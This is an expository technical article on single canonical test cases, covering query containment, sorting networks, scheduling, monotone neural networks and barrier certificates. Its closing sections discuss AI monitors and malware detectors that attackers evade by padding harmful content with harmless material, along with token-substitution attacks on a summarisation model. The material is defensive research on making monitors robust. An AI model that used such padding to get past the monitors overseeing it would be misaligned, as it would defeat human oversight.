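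To prove the theorem, suppose first that Q1 is contained in Q2. Q1 is true of its own canonical database, so Q2 is too. Conversely, suppose that Q2 is true of the canonical database, and let D be any database of which Q1 is true. The values in D that make Q1 true define a homomorphism from the canonical database to D. This map carries the facts that make Q2 true to facts of D, so Q2 is true of D.

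This argument runs in the opposite direction. A conjunctive query that is true of one database is also true of every database above it, so the test goes at the bottom. The canonical database lies below every database of which Q1 is true. Testing the critical instance, at the top, would be useless because every conjunctive query without constants is true of it.

Many queries return a list of answers instead of true or false. The homomorphism then has to keep the returned values in the same positions, which can change whether one query is contained in another. Suciu gives two queries about directed graphs that both require a pair of points with arrows in each direction. The first also requires a path of two arrows leading away from the pair, and the second requires an arrow into each of the pair's points. As yes-or-no questions they are equivalent, because the pair's own arrows meet the extra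 requirements. But if the first query returns the point one step along its path, and the second returns a point with an arrow into the pair, neither is contained in the other.

The proof requires Q2 only to be closed under homomorphisms, so Q2 need not be conjunctive. According to Benedikt and ten Cate, in *Modern Database Dependency Theory*, unions of conjunctive queries have this property, and so do all queries in Datalog, a language that adds recursion. Queries with "not" may lack it. Suppose Q1 is true when anyone follows anyone, and Q2 is true when someone follows a person who does not follow them back. The test passes because Q2 is true of the canonical database {F(a, b)}, but Q1 does not imply Q2, because adding F(b, a) makes Q2 false while Q1 stays true. Suciu notes that no algorithm can decide equivalence for SQL queries in general.

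Unlike a run of the chase on the critical instance, this test always finishes. It may take a long time, though, because containment of conjunctive queries is NP-complete. For example, suppose a canonical database contains three colours and the fact that each differs from the other two, and a query has a variable for each country on a map and a condition that neighbouring countries differ. The query is true of the database exactly when three colours are enough for the map. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem in polynomial time, but most queries are short enough for the test to be practical.

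### How many minimal databases a property has

If Q1 is a union of conjunctive queries, such as "there is a mutual follow or a chain of five", the tester needs a canonical database for each part. The union is true of a database exactly when at least one of these canonical databases maps to it. So if Q2 is closed under homomorphisms and is true of all the canonical databases, it is true of every database where the union is true.

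This method extends to every first-order property of finite databases that is closed under homomorphisms. A first-order property is one that a formula can express with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every", where the last two range over the constants in the database. Benjamin Rossman proved the homomorphism preservation theorem for finite databases in 2005. By this theorem, each first-order property closed under homomorphisms is equivalent, on all finite databases, to a finite union of conjunctive queries, which uses neither "not" nor "for every" even if the original formula does. The canonical databases of the union form a finite list, and every database with the property has a homomorphism from at least one of them.

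The list of test cases can be long. Suppose a factory requires ten safety checks, and either a day inspector or a night inspector may sign each one. The property "every check has a signature" is closed under homomorphisms if the database stores each inspector's signatures for each check in a separate relation. A minimal database with this property contains one signature per check, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. A homomorphism cannot turn a day signature into a night signature, or the reverse, so none of these databases maps to another and a tester needs all 1,024.

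Some properties that are closed under homomorphisms have no finite list of test cases. One example is the property that somebody's chain of managers leads back to that same person. It is closed because a homomorphism carries a loop of managers to a loop, possibly a shorter one. For any finite list of databases that each contain a loop, we can choose a number p greater than the length of at least one loop in each database. A company of p people who manage one another in a single circle has the property. But a loop can map into that circle only if its length is a multiple of p, so no database on the list maps to this company, and a tester who used the list would miss it.

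By Rossman's theorem, it follows that no first-order formula expresses this property, although a short Datalog program does.

### Sorting networks and the zero-one principle

A sorting network sorts numbers by comparing them in pairs. Each number travels along a channel. A comparator (i, j), with i < j, compares the numbers on channels i and j, then puts the smaller on i and the larger on j. The designer fixes the sequence of comparators in advance, so it does not depend on the numbers. Bundala, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks*, point out that this makes the networks suitable for parallel computing and for secure computation between several parties.

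A tester could check a sorting network with n channels by trying all n! orderings of n different numbers. But by the zero-one principle, a network that sorts all 2ⁿ inputs made up of 0s and 1s sorts every input, so ten channels need 1,024 tests instead of 3,628,800.

The proof depends on how comparators interact with monotone functions. Let f be a monotone function that we apply to each number separately. If x is at most y, then f(x) is at most f(y), so

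min(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y))

and the same holds for the maximum. It therefore makes no difference whether we apply f before or after a comparator. Repeating this for each comparator in turn shows that it makes no difference whether we apply f before or after the whole network.

Suppose a network fails to sort some input. Then somewhere in the output, a number b stands just before a smaller number. Define a function that turns every number of at least b into 1 and every smaller number into 0. Because this function is monotone, applying it to the input and then running the network gives the same result as applying it to the original output, so a 1 stands just before a 0. The network therefore fails on an input made up of 0s and 1s, which proves the principle. Théry (2022), in *A Formalisation of Algorithms for Sorting Network*, checked this argument in the proof assistant Coq and then used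 it to verify three standard ways of building sorting networks.

The three-channel network (1,2);(2,3) needs a final comparator (1,2) to sort every input. Without it, the input 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1 after the first comparator and 2, 1, 3 after the second. The 2 comes before the 1, so we set the threshold at 2, replacing values of at least 2 with 1 and smaller values with 0. This turns the input into 1, 1, 0. The first comparator leaves it unchanged, and the second gives 1, 0, 1, which is also out of order. The network sorts the other seven inputs of 0s and 1s correctly, so a tester who skipped 1, 1, 0 would approve a faulty network.

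### Why one sorting test is not enough

A comparator never disturbs numbers that are already in order, so a tester can skip the sorted inputs. With three channels, this leaves four inputs of 0s and 1s. For each of them, some network fails there and nowhere else among the eight:

| Network | The only input of 0s and 1s on which it fails |
|---|---|
| (1,2);(2,3) | 1, 1, 0 |
| (2,3);(1,2) | 1, 0, 0 |
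| (1,3);(1,2) | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1,3);(2,3) | 1, 0, 1 |

A tester who uses only 0s and 1s therefore needs all four. Fewer tests are needed if inputs can have more than two values, because a network that fails on a thresholded input must also fail on the original. If it sorted the original, applying the threshold afterwards would leave the output sorted. In the covering order, each input of 0s and 1s therefore lies below the inputs that produce it. With different thresholds, 2, 3, 1 produces both 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 0, while 3, 1, 2 produces 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, so these two tests are enough for three channels.

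No single test would be enough. As the threshold falls, more of the numbers turn into 1s, so one input can produce at most one pattern with exactly one 1. The patterns 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0 must both be tested, so they need different inputs. With ten channels, there are 252 patterns with exactly five 1s, and all but one are unsorted. Here too, for each unsorted pattern there is a network that fails only on that pattern, so at least 251 tests are necessary. A well-chosen set of 251 orderings is also enough.

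Designers nevertheless tend to use 0s and 1s, which suit the programs that search for networks. Wang (2025), in *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels*, used such a program, a SAT solver, to find a network that sorts 28 numbers in 13 parallel steps, one fewer than the previous best. A 28-channel network has about 268 million possible inputs of 0s and 1s, compared with about 3 × 10²⁹ orderings.

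Fixing part of the network reduces the number of cases further. Wang built the new network partly from five-layer beginnings for 12 channels. The best of these turns the 4,096 possible inputs of 0s and 1s into 34 different outputs. A designer completing a 12-channel sorting network from it would have to check the remaining layers on only those 34 outputs.

### Releasing every task at once

A real-time system has to finish each task before a deadline. A computer that points an antenna at a moving spacecraft, for example, must repeat its calculations at regular intervals while doing other work. Requests for different tasks may arrive at any time relative to each other, so there are infinitely many possible timings.

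In 1973, Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, proved that one timing covers all the others. Their system has one processor, and each task has a fixed priority. When a request arrives for a more important task, the processor immediately interrupts what it is doing. They also assume that:

- requests for each task arrive at constant intervals, called its period;
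- the processor must finish each request before the next one for the same task arrives;
- requests for one task do not depend on the progress of another;
- each task has a constant run time, which can stand for the longest it ever takes.

Start-up and failure-recovery routines may displace the regular tasks, but have no strict deadlines of their own.

A task's response time is the time from a request until the processor finishes it. By the theorem, this time is longest when the request arrives at the same moment as requests for all higher-priority tasks. Liu and Layland call this moment a critical instant. Starting all the tasks together creates a critical instant for every one of them, so the tester can do that and check whether each meets its first deadline. If they all do, no task will miss a deadline, however the requests are timed.

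In their proof, they take one request for a low-priority task and move the requests for a higher-priority task earlier until the first coincides with it. This can't make the low-priority task finish sooner, because the interruptions still take at least as much time and another may fall within the period in which the task is waiting. Repeating this for each higher-priority task produces the critical instant.

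The result also gives a formula. In any stretch of time of length L, a task with period T can make at most L/T new requests, rounded up, and it makes that many if the stretch begins with a request. For a task with run time C, the worst response time R is therefore the smallest positive number that satisfies

R = C + the sum of ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ over all higher-priority tasks j

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and Tⱼ and Cⱼ are the period and run time of task j. This applies when R is no greater than the task's own period.

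In one of Liu and Layland's examples, the first task has period 2 and run time 1, and the second has period 5 and lower priority. Suppose the second task's run time is 2. If both start at time 0, the first task runs from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. The second runs from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, finishing before its deadline of 5. If the second task's request arrives at time 1 instead, it still finishes at 4, so its response time is 3 rather than 4.

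If a running task cannot be interrupted, the simultaneous start may no longer be the worst case. Suppose a high-priority task has period 5 and run time 1, and a low-priority task has period 20 and run time 6. If both start together, the high-priority task goes first whenever their requests coincide and meets all its deadlines. But if the low-priority task starts running just before a high-priority request arrives, that request must wait almost 6 units and misses its deadline of 5.

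### When shorter tasks finish later

With several processors, even the longest run times may not be the worst case. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied identical processors that share a list of tasks, some of which cannot start until others have finished. A free processor takes the first task on the list that is ready to start and runs it without interruption. Graham credits Richards with first pointing out that shortening the tasks, removing restrictions on their order or adding a processor can each delay the finish.

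Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* illustrates the problem with nine tasks, listed in order from T1 to T9. Their run times are 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9. T5 to T8 must wait for T4, and T9 must wait for T1. With three processors, T1 finishes at time 3, while T4 is still running, so T9 is the only task ready to start, and it runs from 3 to 12. The other two processors complete T5 to T8 in the meantime, so all nine tasks are done at time 12.

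If every task becomes one unit shorter, T1 and T4 both finish at time 2, so T5 to T9 all become ready at once. The three processors take T5, T6 and T7, which come first on the list, and T9 can't start until time 5. T9 takes 8 units, so the work finishes at time 13. With a deadline of 12, the system passes the test with the longest run times but fails when every task is shorter.

With the original run times, adding a fourth processor delays the finish to 15. Keeping three processors but removing some of the restrictions on task order delays it to 16. Finishing a task earlier, or having another processor free, changes which tasks are ready when a processor next takes one from the list, and this can leave the longest task until last.

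One test can still give a weaker guarantee. Graham proved that if a run on n processors takes time ω, a second run on n′ processors takes at most

(1 + (n − 1)/n′) × ω

even if the second run has shorter tasks, fewer restrictions on order and a different list. With three processors both times, the limit is 5/3 of the original time, or 20 for the nine tasks. So the test that finished at 12 does not certify a deadline of 12, but it does certify a deadline of 20.

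The proof adds up working time and idle time. The tasks in the second run need at most 3 × 12 = 36 units of work, because the first run completed at least as much work on three processors in 12 units of time. Graham shows that whenever a processor is idle in the second run, another is working on a task from one particular chain, in which each task must wait for the one before. The first run also had to do these tasks one after another, so they take at most 12 units of time. At most two processors can be idle during that time, which gives at most 24 idle units. The total is at most 60 units across three processors, or 20 units of time. Graham also proves that no smaller general bound is possible.

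An engineer who needs to meet the original deadline can change the scheduler so that every task waits for its starting time in the tested schedule, even when a processor is free earlier. Shorter tasks then can't change the order, so each task finishes no later than it did in the test. This gives up some speed when tasks finish early, but the test with the longest run times covers all the others.

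### What the tester must know about the system

The theorem requires Q1 to be a conjunctive query or a union of conjunctive queries, and Q2 to be closed under homomorphisms. You can check both conditions by reading the queries if Q2 uses only "and", "or" and "there is", because every such query is closed. A query that uses "not" may also be closed, but that has to be proved.

The wiring of a sorting network similarly shows whether it contains only comparators. The zero-one principle doesn't apply to sorting programs in general. For example, a program could count the 0s, write that many 0s and fill the remaining places with 1s. It would pass all 1,024 zero-one tests for ten numbers but never return a 7. *Towards Simpler Sorting Networks and Monotone Circuits for Majority* (Dobrokhotova-Maikova, Kozachinskiy and Podolskii, 2023) applies the principle to networks whose comparators sort k numbers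 at once, rather than just two. These larger comparators also give the same result whether we apply a monotone function before or after them.

Testing at the critical instant requires knowing the longest run time of each task. An engineer can read the scheduler's priorities and its rule for interruptions in the code, but the longest run times have to come from measurement or analysis, and a measured maximum may be too low. In the two-task example, the test passes when the second task takes 2 units. If it sometimes takes 3, it finishes at time 6 after a simultaneous start and misses its deadline.

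## Can a learned model be made monotone, so that testing one corner is enough?

An engineer can read a sorting network's comparators off its wiring, but the numbers inside a learned model come from training, and nobody chooses them individually. One test can still cover the whole model if its output never falls when an input rises. Take two small functions of the kind that neural networks compute, where x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1:

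f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5x₁

g = 3·ReLU(x₁) − 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose an output above 2 counts as a failure. Raising either input never lowers f, so f is largest at the top corner, (1, 1), where it equals 1.5. This one evaluation shows that f stays within the limit on the whole square. Testing only that corner would miss g's failure at (1, 0), where g equals 3, because raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers g to −1.

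In the covering order, one point lies below another if none of its coordinates is larger, so the top corner of a box is the greatest element, however many inputs there are. A box with 1,000 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, but testing one of them is enough for a monotone model. If the output falls as an input rises, the tester uses the low end of that input. For example, if a credit model's risk score rises with debt and falls with income, the tester uses the highest debt and the lowest income.

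Like the critical instance, the top corner may be an input that never occurs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, so a failure there may be a false alarm.

Many models are monotone in only some of their inputs. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending, and treated 4 of its 13 inputs as monotone. A tester can fix those four at their worst-case values but still has to cover every combination of the other nine, which would take 512 tests if all nine were yes-or-no questions.

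### Bounding the error between test points

Sometimes a tester wants to know how close a program f stays to a correct function s. If both are monotone, tests at two points a and b, with a below b, limit the error at every point between them:

error ≤ max(f(b) − s(a), s(b) − f(a))

For any x between a and b, f(x) is at most f(b) and s(x) is at least s(a), so f can exceed s by at most f(b) − s(a). Similarly, f can fall short of s by at most s(b) − f(a). If the correct readings at a and b are 20 and 21, and the program returns 20.1 and 21.1, its error between those points is at most 1.1.

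Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013), in *Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software*, place the tests so that the correct outputs are evenly spaced. With this placement, 101 tests guarantee an error of at most 1% of the output range. Evenly spaced inputs require 201 tests for the same guarantee if the function's steepest slope is twice its average slope.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. If one input needs k tests, n inputs need about (nk)ⁿ, which is roughly 40,000 for two inputs at 1%. Knowing more about the function can reduce this number. For example, if f(x, y) = g(x) + g(y), k tests are enough, because f(x, y) is the average of f(x, x) and f(y, y).

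Bishop and colleagues applied the method to an alarm unit under assessment for nuclear power plants. The unit measures quantities such as temperature or pressure and raises an alarm when one crosses a limit. Its software has about 12,000 lines of C. Each reading passes through five functions in turn, and a chain of monotone functions is monotone, so the researchers could examine each function separately.

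Their proof tool, Frama-C, had no way to express a property that compares two calls of the same function, as monotonicity does, so they wrote an extra function that called the code twice and compared the results. They verified three of the five functions with the tool, assuming a few elementary facts about arithmetic. One of the others ran to over 1,000 lines, and they proved much of it by hand, as they did the last one. The proofs took 15 days and the tests one day. Together these showed that, in the chosen configuration, the alarm sounds whenever the input exceeds its limit by more than 1% of the input range. A mistake in the manual proofs could invalidate that guarantee without any test failing.

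A program can fail to be monotone even if each of its branches is monotone. Suppose a program returns x + 5 when x is 0 or less, and x otherwise. Each branch rises with x, but the output drops from 5 to almost 0 as x passes 0. Campion and colleagues give proof rules that catch this. For branches with simple linear conditions, the rules require each branch to be monotone and the output not to drop at the boundary between them.

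### Building a network that cannot fall

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant and applies an activation function such as ReLU. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases as its input rises, raising an input to the network cannot lower any unit's value, so it cannot lower the output. Anyone with access to the weights can check this. The function f passes this check, but g fails because it has a weight of −4.

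Ordinary training would make some weights negative. To prevent this, a designer can let training adjust an unrestricted number v and use its absolute value as the weight.

However, Liu and colleagues point out that a ReLU network with non-negative weights is always convex, so its slope never decreases as an input rises. Such a network can't represent a monotone function that rises and then levels off, such as min(x, 1), even though many real responses have this shape.

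Other designs avoid the restriction. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, take the smallest output of several monotone branches. They prove that such networks can come as close as desired to any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on a box.

### Training first and proving afterwards

Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. For x of at least 0, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals min(x, 1), so it is monotone despite its negative weight. Proving that a network with negative weights is monotone therefore requires analysing its units jointly.

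The slope of a ReLU network depends only on which units are on, meaning that they receive a positive input. In this example, let z₁ be 1 if the first unit is on and 0 if it is off, and let z₂ be the same for the second. The slope is z₁ − z₂. It would be −1 if only the second unit were on, but the second unit is on only when x is above 1, and then the first is on too. The smallest possible slope is therefore 0, which proves that the network is monotone. For g, the slope in x₂ is −4 wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, so no proof of monotonicity exists.

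Liu and colleagues use a solver for mixed-integer linear programs for this search. These are optimisation problems with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. They first train an ordinary network with a penalty for negative slopes, measured at 1,024 random points at each training step. The solver then searches for the smallest slope anywhere in the box. If that slope is negative, they increase the penalty and train again.

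Training with a monotonicity penalty does not guarantee that a network is monotone. In a COMPAS network trained this way, the score for one record behaved correctly when each of the four monotone inputs was varied separately, but it rose when several of them were lowered together. Plotting one input at a time for that record would have missed the violation.

Proving that a network is monotone takes much more computation as the network grows. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 on-or-off variables. For deeper networks, they check that each pair of layers is monotone, which can reject a network that is monotone as a whole but not in every pair. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) describes an exact check for any depth. But in its unconstrained networks, which have two hidden layers of 32 to 64 units, almost every unit could be on in one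 part of the box and off in another. With 64 such units, there are up to 2⁶⁴ on-off combinations, although a solver can rule out many of them together.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking monotonicity is as hard as certifying robustness, which means proving that no input in a given region produces a bad output. The same solvers therefore work for both. Liu and colleagues call monotonicity the greater challenge because it concerns the whole range of inputs, while robustness proofs usually concern a small region around one input, where most units stay on or stay off throughout.

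### Two evaluations for a network that rises and falls

Most useful functions rise in some places and fall in others. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build such functions by subtracting one monotone network from another. If the network is P − N, its output on a box is at most

P(top corner) − N(bottom corner)

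and at least P(bottom corner) − N(top corner). Running the network at two opposite corners therefore bounds its output everywhere in the box.

The function g already has this form, with P = 3·ReLU(x₁) and N = 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The upper bound is 3 − 0 = 3, so this method detects the failure that testing a single corner missed. The lower bound is 0 − 4 = −4, although g never falls below −1. The bounds are always valid, but they can be too wide because they combine P's value at one corner with N's value at another.

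The width of the bounds depends on how the designer splits the function. Fingerhut and colleagues take 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Writing it as x minus 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2, while writing it as min(x, 1) minus max(x − 1, 0) gives −1 and 1. They prove that no split can give narrower bounds here, because the width is always at least the total amount the output rises and falls as x increases. This function rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the width must be at least 2, twice that of the true range. For a monotone function, the total equals the width of the range, so the best bounds are exact.

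Training can find a good split if the designer adds a penalty for wide bounds. For a model of water tanks, the bounds without the penalty were 1.88 times as wide as the range found by sampling. A small penalty removed almost all of the excess width and hardly reduced accuracy, but a penalty 100 times as large made the predictions much worse.

They also compared their method with existing ones on eight-layer networks trained to fit a function of one variable. Interval propagation carries a range of values through each layer. CROWN replaces each activation function with linear bounds, and α-CROWN takes extra time to improve those bounds.

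| Method | Width of bounds relative to sampled range | Time per box |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 1.05 | 0.21 ms |
| Interval propagation | 1.05 | 2.35 ms |
| CROWN | 1.26 | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.00 | 4,330 ms |

The method gave loose bounds on shallow networks. With two layers, they were almost six times as wide as the sampled range, while zonotope propagation, an older method, exceeded the range by only 8% on an ordinary network. The newer method reduced accuracy only slightly on the benchmarks tested, all of which involved predicting numbers rather than categories.

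Fingerhut and colleagues stress that the bounds apply to the network, not to the system it imitates. If a network predicts the water level in a tank, proving that its prediction stays below 2 metres does not prove that the actual level will. That would require the real system to meet the conditions too.

### Certifying a system that changes over time

Suppose a tank overflows at a level of 8. Each hour, half of the water drains out and up to 2 units flow in, so a level of x becomes 0.5x + u an hour later, with u between 0 and 2. The tank starts at 3 or below. A higher level now never leads to a lower level later, so the worst run starts at 3 and receives 2 units every hour. Its levels are 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, approaching 4. Every other run stays at or below these levels at each hour. This worst run is a canonical test case, but it never ends, so a tester cannot finish the test just by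 watching it.

A barrier certificate proves that a system stays safe however long it runs, by checking only single steps. It assigns each state a number and sets a threshold. Every starting state must score at or below the threshold, every unsafe state must score above it, and no step may take the score from at or below the threshold to above it. If these conditions hold, the score never exceeds the threshold, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. In the tank, the level can be the score, with a threshold of 5.

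This still leaves infinitely many steps to check. Jafarpour, Nadali and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates*, reduce them to a finite number when both the system and the score are monotone. They divide the states into boxes, then check the score at the top corner of each box of starting states and at the bottom corner of each box of unsafe states. For each box whose bottom corner scores at or below the threshold, they simulate one step from its top corner with the largest inflow and check that the resulting score is also at or below the threshold.

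With boxes one unit wide, the tank example needs six simulated steps, one for each box starting at levels 0 to 5. The hardest case starts from 6, the top of the last box, and leads to 0.5 × 6 + 2 = 5, which just passes. Every other state in a box lies below its top corner, so a step from that state leads to a score no higher than the one tested.

With many variables, a suitable score is harder to find, so Jafarpour and colleagues represent it as a neural network with non-negative weights and train it until all the corner checks pass. The tester needs a simulator but not the equations inside it. Alavi and colleagues extended the method and proved that every safe monotone system has a monotone barrier certificate if every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. An upper limit on traffic density meets that condition. A room that must be neither too hot nor too cold would need a separate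 certificate for each limit.

The method was tested on systems with up to 13,659 variables. For a road divided into 1,000 cells, it used 151,001 simulator queries and about nine minutes to certify that no cell would exceed a density of 40 if all started at 5 or less. For a population model with 100 variables, it needed 107 queries, while a rival method that relies on a limit on how fast the system can change would have needed at least 2¹⁰⁰ samples.

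The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variables if the number of boxes stays fixed. Training may also fail to find a certificate for a safe system, in which case the tester can't tell whether the system is safe.

These experiments rely on outside knowledge that the system is monotone, such as a mathematical analysis of the traffic model. Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one by separating the influences that raise each variable from those that lower it. But this embedding resembles splitting a network into P − N, and the bounds can become too loose in the same way.

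### Searching for a pair that breaks the rule

Sampling a model's outputs cannot prove that it is monotone, although a single pair of inputs can prove that it is not. Testing every input is rarely possible, since even thirteen features with ten possible values each give ten trillion combinations.

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives the example of a bank's loan model. A customer with an income of 30,000 dollars, no children and a contract length of 9 qualifies for a high loan. With a contract length of 10 and everything else the same, the customer qualifies only for a medium one. Neither output is wrong on its own, so a test has to compare the two. The model introduced this reversal when it generalised, as the training data did not contain it.

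To find such pairs, Sharma and Wehrheim train a decision tree to imitate the model. They use a solver to find pairs on which the tree breaks the rule, then try those pairs on the model. If the model obeys the rule on all of them, they retrain the tree on the model's answers and search again. They tested 90 models, trained with nine algorithms on ten datasets, and found violations in 68. Random testing that spread its pairs widely found violations in 58, and a standard property-testing tool found them in 42.

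One of the algorithms, LightGBM, has an option that is supposed to guarantee monotonicity. The new method found violations in two of the ten LightGBM models, which both other methods missed, so a claim that software enforces monotonicity also needs checking. However, the new method missed violations in nine models where at least one of the other methods found some.

When a model's results vary by chance, comparing its behaviour on two inputs takes more runs. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) improves NOMOS, a testing tool that handles such comparisons. One example is a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Starting higher gives it more time, so it should land successfully at least as often. One test plays ten games from each of two starting heights, with the same random disturbances for both, and compares the number of successful landings.

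The improved tool stops as soon as the remaining games cannot change the result. Suppose the program has landed six times from the harder start and twice from the easier one, with three games left. It can reach at most five landings from the easier start, so it has already failed the comparison. Skipping such games made testing a median of 33% faster, and the tool found the same number of bugs.

### Which inputs have a meaningful order

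The corner test is most useful where people already agree on which direction is worse. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Sensor readings and traffic densities also have natural orders, and some malware detectors order programs by the features those programs contain.

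A numeric input may not have a useful order. Sharma and Wehrheim's loan data includes the number of children, but the loans in it neither rise nor fall consistently with that number. Body temperature is dangerous when it is too high or too low, so a model whose risk score must rise with temperature would score hypothermia as less risky than a normal temperature. Even with this error, the model would pass a corner test for an upper limit on its score. A designer can sometimes fix this by using the distance from normal temperature as the input.

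Free text has no obvious order of this kind. One option is to place a text below any text that adds words to it, but adding "not" to "the medicine is safe" reverses its meaning. Another is to rank texts by how dangerous a request is, but somebody has to decide how to compare a request about poisons with one about computer viruses. Neither order has a text above all the others.

In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) instead define an order on the model's internal states. These states are long lists of numbers that represent the text. They choose directions in these lists, for example by training simple classifiers on pairs of prompts where one is stronger than the other. "The medication has side effects" would rank below a version that calls the effects severe and says patients need medical supervision. One internal state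 lies below another if it scores no higher in any chosen direction.

They applied this to T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. They made only the feed-forward parts of its layers monotone. These parts process each word separately, after attention has combined information from different words. They left attention unrestricted so that the model could still handle words such as "not".

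The change made one kind of attack less effective. The attack replaced up to five tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the model worse at summarising news articles. It succeeded on 63% of 100 articles with an ordinary fine-tuned model and on 19% with the monotone version, whose summaries were slightly worse when there was no attack. A second attack, which put the same short string before every article, had almost no effect on either model. Both attacks were meant to worsen summaries, not to obtain harmful answers.

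Cooper and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Attention can reverse the order between one monotone part and the next, so the model as a whole is not monotone, and testing a single prompt cannot certify its behaviour on the others.

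## Which AI monitors keep their alarm when harmless content is added?

A monitor is a program that scores inputs, outputs or actions and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A tester wants to know whether it still raises the alarm when somebody surrounds a harmful item with harmless material. Ranking texts by added words is useful for this test, even though it does not rank them by danger.

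In the added-content order, one item lies below another if the second is the first plus added content. An app lies below the same app with a calendar built in, and an email lies below the same email with three paragraphs of small talk. A monitor is monotone in this order if adding content never lowers its score. If such a monitor flags a harmful item, it also flags every padded version, so the unpadded item is the canonical test case for all of them. (This is the mirror form of the argument, in which success carries upward.)

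Each harmful item needs its own test, because the only starting point two unrelated viruses share may be an empty file, which no useful monitor flags. The guarantee also covers only files made by adding to the item tested. If an analyst tests a virus that its author has already padded, an alarm covers further additions to that file, but not the same virus with different padding. If the analyst can strip the file down to its harmful core and the monitor flags that, the guarantee covers every file made by adding to the core.

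Monotonicity guarantees that padding cannot remove an alarm, but not that the alarms are correct or that the monitor catches the unpadded item. For example, monitors that flag everything and monitors that flag nothing are both monotone.

### Malware that can only grow

Malware detection is the clearest case because the attacker has to keep the program working. Removing parts of a program may break it, while adding unused code or data usually doesn't. Many detectors are static, meaning they read features such as requested permissions from a file without running it.

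Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, place one program below another in the order if the attacker can turn the first into the second with the available changes. A detector is robust if no such change turns a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one.

A detector is provably robust if both its features and its classifier are monotone. A feature is monotone if the attacker's changes can never lower it. For example, the number of sections in a file is monotone if the attacker can add sections but not remove them. The proportion of a certain byte in the file is not monotone, because adding other bytes lowers it.

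Conversely, their second proposition is that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier applied to suitably transformed features. The proof ranks programs by the detector's score and builds the new features from that ranking. It assumes that the attacker's changes never lower the score, but robustness requires only that the score stay above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the score could fall from 0.9 to 0.7. The proof works if the yes-or-no verdict replaces the score, because the attacker's changes can turn a robust detector's verdict from benign to malicious but not back. The construction doesn't show a designer how to find good features, because it starts from a detector that is already robust.

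Gimenez and colleagues tested the first proposition on Windows programs. They chose 40 features that an attacker would struggle to reduce without the source code, and compared detectors using these features with detectors using EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. They then used eight automated attacks to try to disguise 200 malicious programs that each detector had recognised. In the table, separation is the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

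| Classifier | Features | Separation | Programs that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40 chosen | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |

With EMBER features, the monotone network resisted fewer attacks than the ordinary one. The values of many of those features can fall when an attacker adds content, and a monotone classifier then lowers its score or leaves it unchanged. With the 40 chosen features, both networks resisted every attack. Only the monotone one comes with a proof, but it was much worse at telling malicious programs from harmless ones.

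A designer can also try to learn monotone features from examples of attacks. If an attacker swaps one function for an equivalent, the count of the first falls, but the combined count of the two stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues trained a network to find such combinations and feed them to a monotone classifier. Its separation was 93.0%, and 96.0% of the programs resisted every attack. The guarantee holds only if the training examples show every kind of change the attacker can make.

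### Keeping the strongest evidence

Many Android malware detectors represent an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that linear models and ordinary neural networks begin by adding up a contribution from each string. Some contributions are negative, so enough harmless strings can cancel the evidence from harmful ones.

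The MalSets detector keeps the strongest evidence of each kind. It converts each string separately into a list of 200 numbers, takes the maximum in each position across all the strings, and combines these maxima using weights that are never negative.

Suppose there are two positions, and an app has two strings with the values (5, 1) and (2, 3). The maxima are 5 and 3. Adding a string with the values (1, 4) raises the second maximum to 4 and leaves the first unchanged. With weights of 1 and 1, the score rises from 8 to 9. With weights of 1 and −1, it would fall from 2 to 1, so taking the maximum doesn't by itself stop an added string from lowering the score. The part that converts strings into numbers needs no restriction because it handles each string separately, so an added string can't change the others' numbers.

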